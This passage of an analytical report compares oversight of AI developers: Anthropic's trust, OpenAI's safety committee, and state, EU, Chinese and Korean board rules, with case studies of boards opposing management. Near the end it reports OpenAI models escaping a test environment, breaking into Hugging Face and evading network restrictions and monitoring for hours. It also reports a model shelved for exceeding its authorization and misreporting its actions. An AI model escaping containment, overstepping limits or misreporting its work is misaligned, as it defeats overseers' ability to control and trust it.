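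Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly AI-compiled version of a CTV News report, gives a different count. In this version, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

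These accounts are consistent if the seventh seat formally belongs to the trust but has a condition attached. That is an inference from press reports, not from the prospectus itself, and the condition appears only in the weakest of the three accounts. KSL confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a company if one shareholder controls the election of most directors. At Anthropic that shareholder is the trust, so its power over the board allows a founder to help choose new directors.

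The condition would matter most in an open dispute. Suppose the trustees want to remove Dario Amodei, and the three directors elected by shareholders support him. If the trust can fill four seats freely, it can install four new directors, who can dismiss him by four votes to three. If it can fill only three, the result depends on whoever already holds the seventh seat. If that seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three and he keeps his job. The nominating committee could therefore protect him by failing to agree on a candidate.

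In calmer times, the condition has the more reasonable purpose of giving the trust and the founders a director both can accept. That director may be better able to settle a dispute than a fourth trust appointee. Whether this is worth losing a clear majority depends on how likely the trustees are to need one.

### Whether the trust is powerless

In 2024, critics in the AI safety community argued that Anthropic's trust might be unable to do anything that shareholders disliked. Their main evidence was a clause that lets a supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's announcement had not given the size of that supermajority, and the critics worried that a few large investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach it. They also pointed out that the clause could restrain the trustees even if shareholders never used it, because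 trustees who expected to lose their powers might avoid a fight.

The designers had defended the clause in advance. Morley and colleagues call it a failsafe that protects shareholders if the trustees misuse their position, and explain that the required majority grows as the trust gains power. Anthropic adds that people rarely get a new structure right on the first try, so it wanted a way to correct mistakes. The company called the trust an experiment it wasn't ready to recommend to others. Otherwise, major changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the shareholders or, until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board, the directors.

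The founders' 50.1% vote may have changed the balance. If the Class F share counts in a vote to amend the trust, neither the founders nor outside investors can reach a supermajority alone. For example, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes if the threshold were two-thirds, and about 70% if it were 85%. Under any such rule, the trustees would have more reason to avoid offending the founders than anyone else. The old worry about Amazon and Google is also weaker to the extent that business partners hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote.

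Morley and colleagues mention that the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees break its rules. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no such beneficiaries, so Delaware law allows the agreement to name someone else to enforce it. This right lets shareholders make trustees follow the rules, which is different from telling them whom to elect. Critics worried that investors could use it to take control, but that complaint has mostly faded.

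The charge of secrecy was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the share classes, the directors and the limits on the trust's vote, as US securities law requires before a company sells shares. OpenAI is still private and doesn't yet have to publish as much, though the attorneys general have made some of its terms public.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Head Topics quotes, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced their work helps humanity that they don't ask how to measure the benefit. Trustees who share that conviction could agree with management too easily, even if they are financially independent.

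Anthropic's trust elects directors who can dismiss the chief executive, so calling it powerless goes too far. However, it is weakest when the founders are united against it, and it has no quick way to stop a release. OpenAI's committee can stop a release quickly, but many members of the board it belongs to also help run the business it checks.

### Grading governance from documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares governance at nine developers in four countries. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey until 3 June 2026, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts each graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

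The governance grade uses four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure and whether it puts safety ahead of profit in an enforceable way. The other three concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers each chose how to weight the indicators. An A requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level, and an F means there is no credible system.

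| Developer | Home country | Governance grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a US parent company | C- | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | No |
| Z.ai | China | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F | No |
| xAI | US | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | No |

Anthropic leads here, although Stelling and colleagues had scored it far below OpenAI for oversight by a risk committee of the board. They looked for a specific committee in each company's written safety policy, whereas the institute's panel considered the company's whole structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The index's governance grade is weak evidence of whether directors can stop a release, since most of its indicators measure something else.

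The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews test results, and the institute recommended ending that power. If leaders overrode the group, the foundation's committee could still halt the release, but only if it heard about the disagreement. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Reviewers found that Meta's policy gave its board of directors no power over releases.

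The low Chinese grades are harder to interpret. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't expect every company to publish as US companies do. Even so, its first recommendation to all three Chinese developers was to publish a safety framework and a description of their governance. An F can therefore mean that a company has no internal check, or that it has one and has told only its regulator. Mistral raised a related objection. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, quotes the company as replying that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. That is fair for some of the safety tests, but it doesn't explain why a developer of open models would need less oversight of its managers.

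The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. Some of its indicators also matter to its own work. Companies score higher on one for answering its survey and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Neither counts toward the governance grade.

Meta is an example of how much a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, and the company received full marks for protecting people who report violations of its safety commitments. But Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.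 Employees deciding whether to report a problem will probably pay more attention to her case than to the policy.

Companies can also rewrite their policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. An oversight board that can enforce only the current policy loses much of its power if managers change that policy first. OpenAI's committee is partly protected against this because Delaware's terms let it halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

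Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was too little to grade, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. Employees at those companies may have had no complaints, or no safe way to raise them.

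## What AI laws and codes require of boards in different countries

The AI laws and codes of the United States, the European Union and South Korea let most companies decide whether to have an independent board check their managers. China requires many AI companies to have an ethics committee that can reject a research project, but the company's own employees may hold all but one of the seats.

### The White House accord

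The one-page accord of 29 September 2026 contains four layers of commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. First, the company's controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure managers fix any problems.

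The committee is supposed to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the accord mentions no veto over releases, no staff and no budget. If managers refused to fix a flaw, the committee would probably have to persuade the rest of the board of directors to overrule them.

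The accord also doesn't define "independent". US stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they don't work for the company and have no significant business with it. Meta could fill a committee with such people, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any of them. It also isn't clear which board the accord applies to when a developer is part of a larger company. Google belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

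CNA reports that the companies and the administration set deadlines on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. The White House described only the committee deadline as an aim.

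The order of these dates is a problem because a company that doesn't yet have a suitable committee will hire its auditor first, so managers will probably choose the auditor whose reports the committee relies on. US law on financial audits instead has a committee of independent directors appoint a listed company's auditor, because managers might otherwise pick one who asks few questions.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the government doesn't certify it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also gives companies no common testing method. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a group of about ten people would oversee it.

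Critics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. The best argument for the accord is that companies can set up a committee in a few months, whereas Congress might take years to require one. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

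Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, and might certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are still undecided.

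### How state laws can make a promise binding

Two state laws could give the accord some of the legal force it lacks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted weapon or cyberattack that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

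The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices. Neither AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, nor the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a board committee, outside members or a veto. The closest U.S. equivalent is in Delaware's terms for OpenAI, which bind only that company.

But both laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having a board committee approve every major model, and managers then release one without asking the committee. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework had not mentioned the committee, managers could have ignored it without breaking this rule.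 A company can therefore make the committee's approval a legal requirement by writing it into the framework, but the risk of a penalty gives the company a reason to leave it out.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which the rule applies, so a company might accept the fine to release a model early. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so they can still weaken a committee, but it is harder to do so quietly. Both laws also ban materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so managers would be taking a legal risk if they falsely announced that a committee had reviewed a model.

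California's law also gives directors a source of information that the RAISE Act doesn't. A large developer must let employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It needn't share a report with an officer or director accused in it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a strict board needs a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control, and these reports partly meet that need. But a warning made just after one quarterly briefing may not reach the directors for three months, and the model may already be on sale by then.

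SB 53 also protects these employees from retaliation. A court can quickly order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal, which would have helped Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed trade commissioner. However, outside members of an oversight board are usually not employees, so the protection usually doesn't cover them.

Regulators receive reports from the company rather than from its board. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states also receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Both exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals, so outsiders won't learn whether a particular company's directors knew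 about an incident.

New York's regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication. It could probably make companies disclose who sits on their safety committees, but the act gives it no clear power to require companies to create these committees. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, a week after the financial regulator opened registration for large developers.

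*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The third layer of the accord will then have a legal counterpart in at least one state, but the fourth, the board committee, will still have none.

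An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". The main argument for this approach is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for that reason. The argument is convincing for technical tests, which can be out of date within a year. It is less convincing for boards, because a rule that managers can't dismiss the people who check them would still make sense as models change.

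Even the light approach may not last, because an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. If the challenges succeeded, the accord's committees would lose their only current route to legal force.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. The act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led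 the code's drafting still assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

The code's eighth commitment covers who in a company is responsible for these risks. It uses terms from European company law, which distinguishes the executives who run a company from the people who supervise them. In Germany, the two groups sit on separate boards. In a US company, the board of directors supervises the executives, although the chief executive often sits on it.

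A company that signs the code must divide four jobs among these levels: overseeing the whole system for managing risk, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving the overseers assurance that the system works. Under the code, a company is presumed to have done this properly if, among other things, a committee of its supervisory body or another suitable independent body, such as a council, oversees the system. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. Everyone with one of these jobs needs enough staff, money, information and computing power to do it.

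The code's description of a board's role is the most detailed in the four jurisdictions. A safety committee of the board of directors would clearly fit it, and the phrase about another independent body might cover Anthropic's trust or an external board. But the code doesn't specify how many members must come from outside the company or give the overseers a veto.

Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. Meta refused to sign but still has to meet the act's requirements, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, access to models or a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For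 a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 400 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The Commission can impose that fine for breaking the act, but not for lacking a board committee alone. A company without one would have to convince officials that its other arrangements control the risks well enough. Signatories must notify the Commission's AI Office of their framework, including who is responsible for what, and settle its contents at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Officials can therefore see the structure on paper before a release, but their ability to find out whether the committee read the test results depends partly on how many staff they have. The code's chairs thought the office's AI safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

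### China's ethics committees

China relies on ethics committees, which hospitals and universities have long used to approve research on people. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in 2023, which took effect that December. Organisations that work on AI, including companies and universities, must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The measures don't define "sensitive" precisely, so a developer has some room to argue that its work isn't sensitive.

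A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts and specialists in fields such as ethics and law. It must have both men and women, and at least one member from outside the organisation. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. The organisation must provide money, staff and office space and protect the committee's independence, but it also chooses the members.

Research that needs a review can't start without the committee's approval. The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse, and it normally has 30 days to decide. It rechecks approved projects, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks have changed.

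The Chinese rules require at least two-thirds of the members present to support a decision. If seven attend, a project needs five votes, so three members can block it. The earlier example of a five-vote rule assumed three members with independent judgment, but the Chinese rules guarantee only one outsider, whom six employees can outvote.

Some projects need a second review by experts whom a government body selects. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger people's safety or health. Members of the company's own committee can't take part. The second review partly makes up for the first committee's lack of independence from the company, but its reviewers depend on the state. The government can waive this review if another approval process already covers the ethical questions.

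In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate measures for AI. The draft kept the committee system and added service centres that could review projects for organisations unable to do so themselves. This could help small developers, since a company with 40 employees would struggle to find seven suitable committee members. An outside centre may also be more willing to refuse a project than the developer's own staff.

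A company has to register its committee on a government platform and report on the committee's work every year. The measures don't require it to publish the committee's decisions, so nobody outside the government can count how often these committees refuse a project. The lack of a publication requirement may also partly explain the Chinese developers' low governance grades in the AI Safety Index. An organisation that skips a required review or obtains approval by fraud can be punished under other laws, but the measures set no fines of their own.

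The measures also focus on research rather than releases. Approval to develop a system isn't necessarily approval to sell it, and a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected when the project began. The committee could learn of these abilities through its yearly checks, but only if the research team reports them.

### South Korea's voluntary committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, lets AI companies and research organisations set up private ethics committees but doesn't require them to. A committee can check whether the organisation follows national ethical principles, look into threats to safety and human rights, supervise research and train staff.

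The organisation decides how its committee works, within a few limits. The members can't all be of the same sex. At least one must know enough to judge whether a project is socially and ethically acceptable, and at least one must come from outside the organisation. The act doesn't set a minimum size or give the committee the power to stop a project, and there is no penalty for not having a committee.

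Other parts of the act are compulsory. Developers of the largest models must manage risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), for violations such as disobeying an order to correct a problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

A voluntary committee with an outside member can still help a company whose managers want to hear objections. But the managers who most need a check are the least likely to create one, and the act gives them no incentive to do so.

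### The rules side by side

| Rule | Duty or option | Outside members | Power to stop a project | Report to a regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise to have a board committee | "Independent" committee, with no definition | None stated | None required | None |
| California's SB 53 | No duty to have a board; the company must describe its internal governance | None required | None | From the company, on incidents and internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaking its own framework |
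| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | None required | None | From the company, on incidents and internal use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Committee of the supervisory body or another independent body, with no minimum number of outsiders | None stated | From the company, on its framework and models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |
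| China's 2023 measures | Duty for AI organisations doing sensitive research | At least one | Yes | Registration and a yearly report | Depends on other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Option | At least one | None | None for the committee | None for lacking a committee |

No jurisdiction combines a veto with a majority of independent members, so a developer that wanted both would have to go beyond the law everywhere. China's committees can refuse a project, but employees can control them. Under the accord, committees should consist of independent directors, but they have no explicit power to refuse anything.

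Some companies do more than the law requires. Naver's safety policy scored well on oversight by a risk committee, although South Korean law doesn't require one. A company can also do less than its documents suggest. It can register a committee in China that approves every project in ten minutes, or hold the accord's January meeting without showing the directors any test results. Readers can't tell from the texts how much members know, how long they spend on a case or what happens to those who object.

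### Could one committee satisfy all four?

A US developer with laboratories in Dublin, Seoul and Shanghai might want a single committee to satisfy the rules in all four jurisdictions. The accord calls for a committee of the board of directors, so every member has to be a director. Such a committee would also satisfy the EU code. South Korea doesn't require a committee, but one counts under the act only if it includes both men and women, someone qualified to judge ethical questions, and an outsider.

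China's membership requirements are harder to meet but not impossible. The company would need seven directors with the right mix of technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Anthropic, whose seven directors include two executives, would need a larger board. Regulators might also disagree about whether independent directors count as outsiders, since they aren't employees but do help govern the company.

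The single committee does not meet China's rule that a registered committee must approve sensitive research before it starts. The duty falls on the organisation that does the research, here the Shanghai subsidiary, and the California parent's committee isn't the subsidiary's own. The subsidiary may ask another qualified committee to do the review, but a group of US directors would probably have to register with the Chinese government and report to it every year. The group would then answer to the Chinese government for some of its work while overseeing models that the US government considers important to national security. Secrecy laws could make this impossible even if both governments were willing to try.

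The workload is another obstacle. A board committee that meets every three months could leave a new application waiting about 90 days, three times the normal limit for a Chinese review. Monthly meetings would solve this, but approving individual projects would leave directors less time for the company's overall risks. They would also be judging a risk management system that included their own approvals.

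The company therefore needs at least two committees. One at the parent company could serve for the United States, the EU and South Korea, and a second in Shanghai could review research there. If the parent's committee also had a veto over Shanghai projects, either committee could stop one, but the Shanghai committee couldn't stop the parent company from moving the same work to Dublin. For joint projects between the United States and China, the Chinese measures require each partner to pass any ethics review its own country requires, so approval in California wouldn't replace approval in Shanghai.

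Few US developers face this exact problem today. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, but Nvidia, which signed the accord, has engineers in Shanghai. Chinese developers that offer advanced models in Europe face the reverse problem. An ethics committee made up mostly of employees would meet the rules at home, but the AI Office would be unlikely to accept it as independent. To follow the European code, a company such as Alibaba would probably need to give the job to a board committee as well.

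## What happened when boards opposed management

None of these laws and codes guarantees a board both independence and a veto, so a board's effectiveness depends largely on what happens when it disagrees with management. Four cases have enough public information to examine: the collapse of a Google advisory council in 2019, the resignations from Axon's ethics board in 2022, the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model in 2026. Employees influenced the result more than the board did at Google and in the 2023 OpenAI case.

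### Google's council, which never met

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The council could only advise, and Google had chosen all eight members.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against a member of the company's council, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. James was then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, according to Schuett and colleagues.

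The council never reviewed a project, so it never got as far as opposing management. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether outside advisers can influence a company, but it does show that a board needs some support from employees as well as managers. Google could have replaced one member or let somebody else choose the members. Ending the council was easier, and Google lost little by doing so because the council hadn't yet given any useful advice.

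### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon's board was also only advisory, but it had three years to influence the company. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put facial recognition in police body cameras, and Axon agreed. Axon also said the technology wasn't accurate enough yet, so it might have made the same decision without the board's advice.

In 2022 Axon asked its oversight board about a small trial of taser-armed drones, which police would use when they might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted two to one against the trial and listed safeguards in case Axon went ahead. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then announced a much more ambitious plan to put armed drones in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon did not consult the board about this plan first. The members had studied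 police use of armed drones but had never reviewed the product Smith announced.

The board criticized the plan publicly, and nine members resigned. As the resignations became known, Smith paused the project and said he had meant to start a discussion. He had ignored the board's private vote and backed down only after a public protest, so publicity probably mattered more than the advice. It's harder to tell how much the resignations added, because they came within days of the board's statement and bad press.

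The members also lost their chance to influence Axon's next product. The company replaced the board later that year with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the business and, according to Time, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

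Toner's main complaint was that the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job, as she told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in the interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. In a 2024 podcast, which Fortune (2024) reported, she accused Altman of withholding information and misrepresenting events for years. She said he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

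The ChatGPT example is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI regarded the product as a research preview and developers could already use similar models. But a board that doesn't know about a release can't decide whether the release needs its attention. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's account.

Sutskever was the other directors' inside source. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, report that he sent secret memos to three of them that autumn, after weeks of private talks about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, adds that the evidence included seventy pages of internal Slack messages. Sutskever was afraid of Altman, so he sent it in a form that would disappear.

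In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. This fits Warther's model, in which directors stay quiet until they expect support. Sutskever also testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The directors were therefore relying on two of Altman's senior colleagues for information instead of on Altman.

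The directors prepared Altman's dismissal in secret because, according to Toner, he would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had suspected anything. Secrecy kept him from acting first, but it also left employees and Microsoft, the main investor, with almost no warning and very little explanation.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They complained that the directors had given no evidence for their accusations, had endangered the company's work, and had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The employees also had money at stake, since they held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Toner offered another explanation, saying that employees had heard they must choose between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that some feared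 opposing him. An employee could have had all of these motives, and the letter can't show how many people signed for each.

Investors pressed for Altman's return too. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer used intimidation to pressure her. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; of the four, only D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman also gave up their seats, but Altman got his back in March 2024.

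Altman says he was ready to accept his dismissal until other people fought it. The New Yorker's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, suggests he was more active. He called his house a "government-in-exile" and said he spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. People on a call with him after the dismissal remember the directors pressing him to admit a pattern of deception, and Altman replying that he couldn't change his personality. He doesn't remember saying this but doesn't deny it. Some observers took his side, including the journalist Kara Swisher. According to Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, she thought the directors were clumsy and had no legitimate reason to doubt Altman's honesty. Marcus himself thinks later evidence has favored the directors.

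After Altman's return, a committee of the new board of directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes the conclusion, reported by new chair Bret Taylor, that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's summary of the review also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

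Most of the review is consistent with Toner's account, although Altman's supporters treat it as a vindication. She has said that the directors could no longer trust what Altman told them, not that they had found a dangerous model. If he misled them about safety procedures, that was a safety problem even if no particular product was unsafe. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI never gave the full report to employees, the press or the public, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed that accusation.

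In November 2026 an interviewer asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again, and she answered "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She said the directors had known it would be painful, and argued that the world would be in a bad position if its future depended on one person being trustworthy.

### OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model

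By 2026, OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt a release. In July of that year, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company found that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development because the policy required stronger safeguards first.

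The first training pause became public on 18 August. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

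OpenAI released Astra in early September. On 20 September, another model in training found a way around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system noticed after about 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules, summarized in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), gave staff 30 minutes after a serious alert to rule out a false alarm and told them to pause the activity if they couldn't. But some alerts in September did not receive the severity rating that OpenAI expected.

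No committee of part-time directors could have stopped that run in time, but one could have asked afterwards why staff took so long and whether managers had fixed the problem. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains these models without internet access.

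During this second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users accurately what it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is strong evidence that someone at OpenAI was willing to give up a major launch for safety, but not that the committee was responsible.

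| Event in 2026 | Who explained it publicly | What is known about the committee's part | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause, August | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI's statement did not mention it | Whether it asked for the pause or heard about it afterwards |
| Release of Astra, September | OpenAI | It had the final say | How members voted, and whether they set conditions |
| Second pause, September | OpenAI | No public role | Whether it set conditions for resuming |
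| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | Saachi Jain | No public role | Whether it saw the test results before managers decided |

The claim about Astra comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The article also reports that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September, and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the pauses and the shelved model as things that "we" had done. It added that the company's safety decisions "may be" reviewed with the internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, which does not commit managers to taking every such decision to the committee. OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more, as in 2024, when it confirmed that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1,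 one of its reasoning models, before the release.

OpenAI's managers had several reasons to be cautious even without a committee. The company's safety policy required safeguards, the incidents were already in the news, and company leaders were due to meet President Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement. Managers may also have expected the committee to refuse, especially since Paul Christiano had joined it 19 days before the announcement. OpenAI has not published its managers' original plans.

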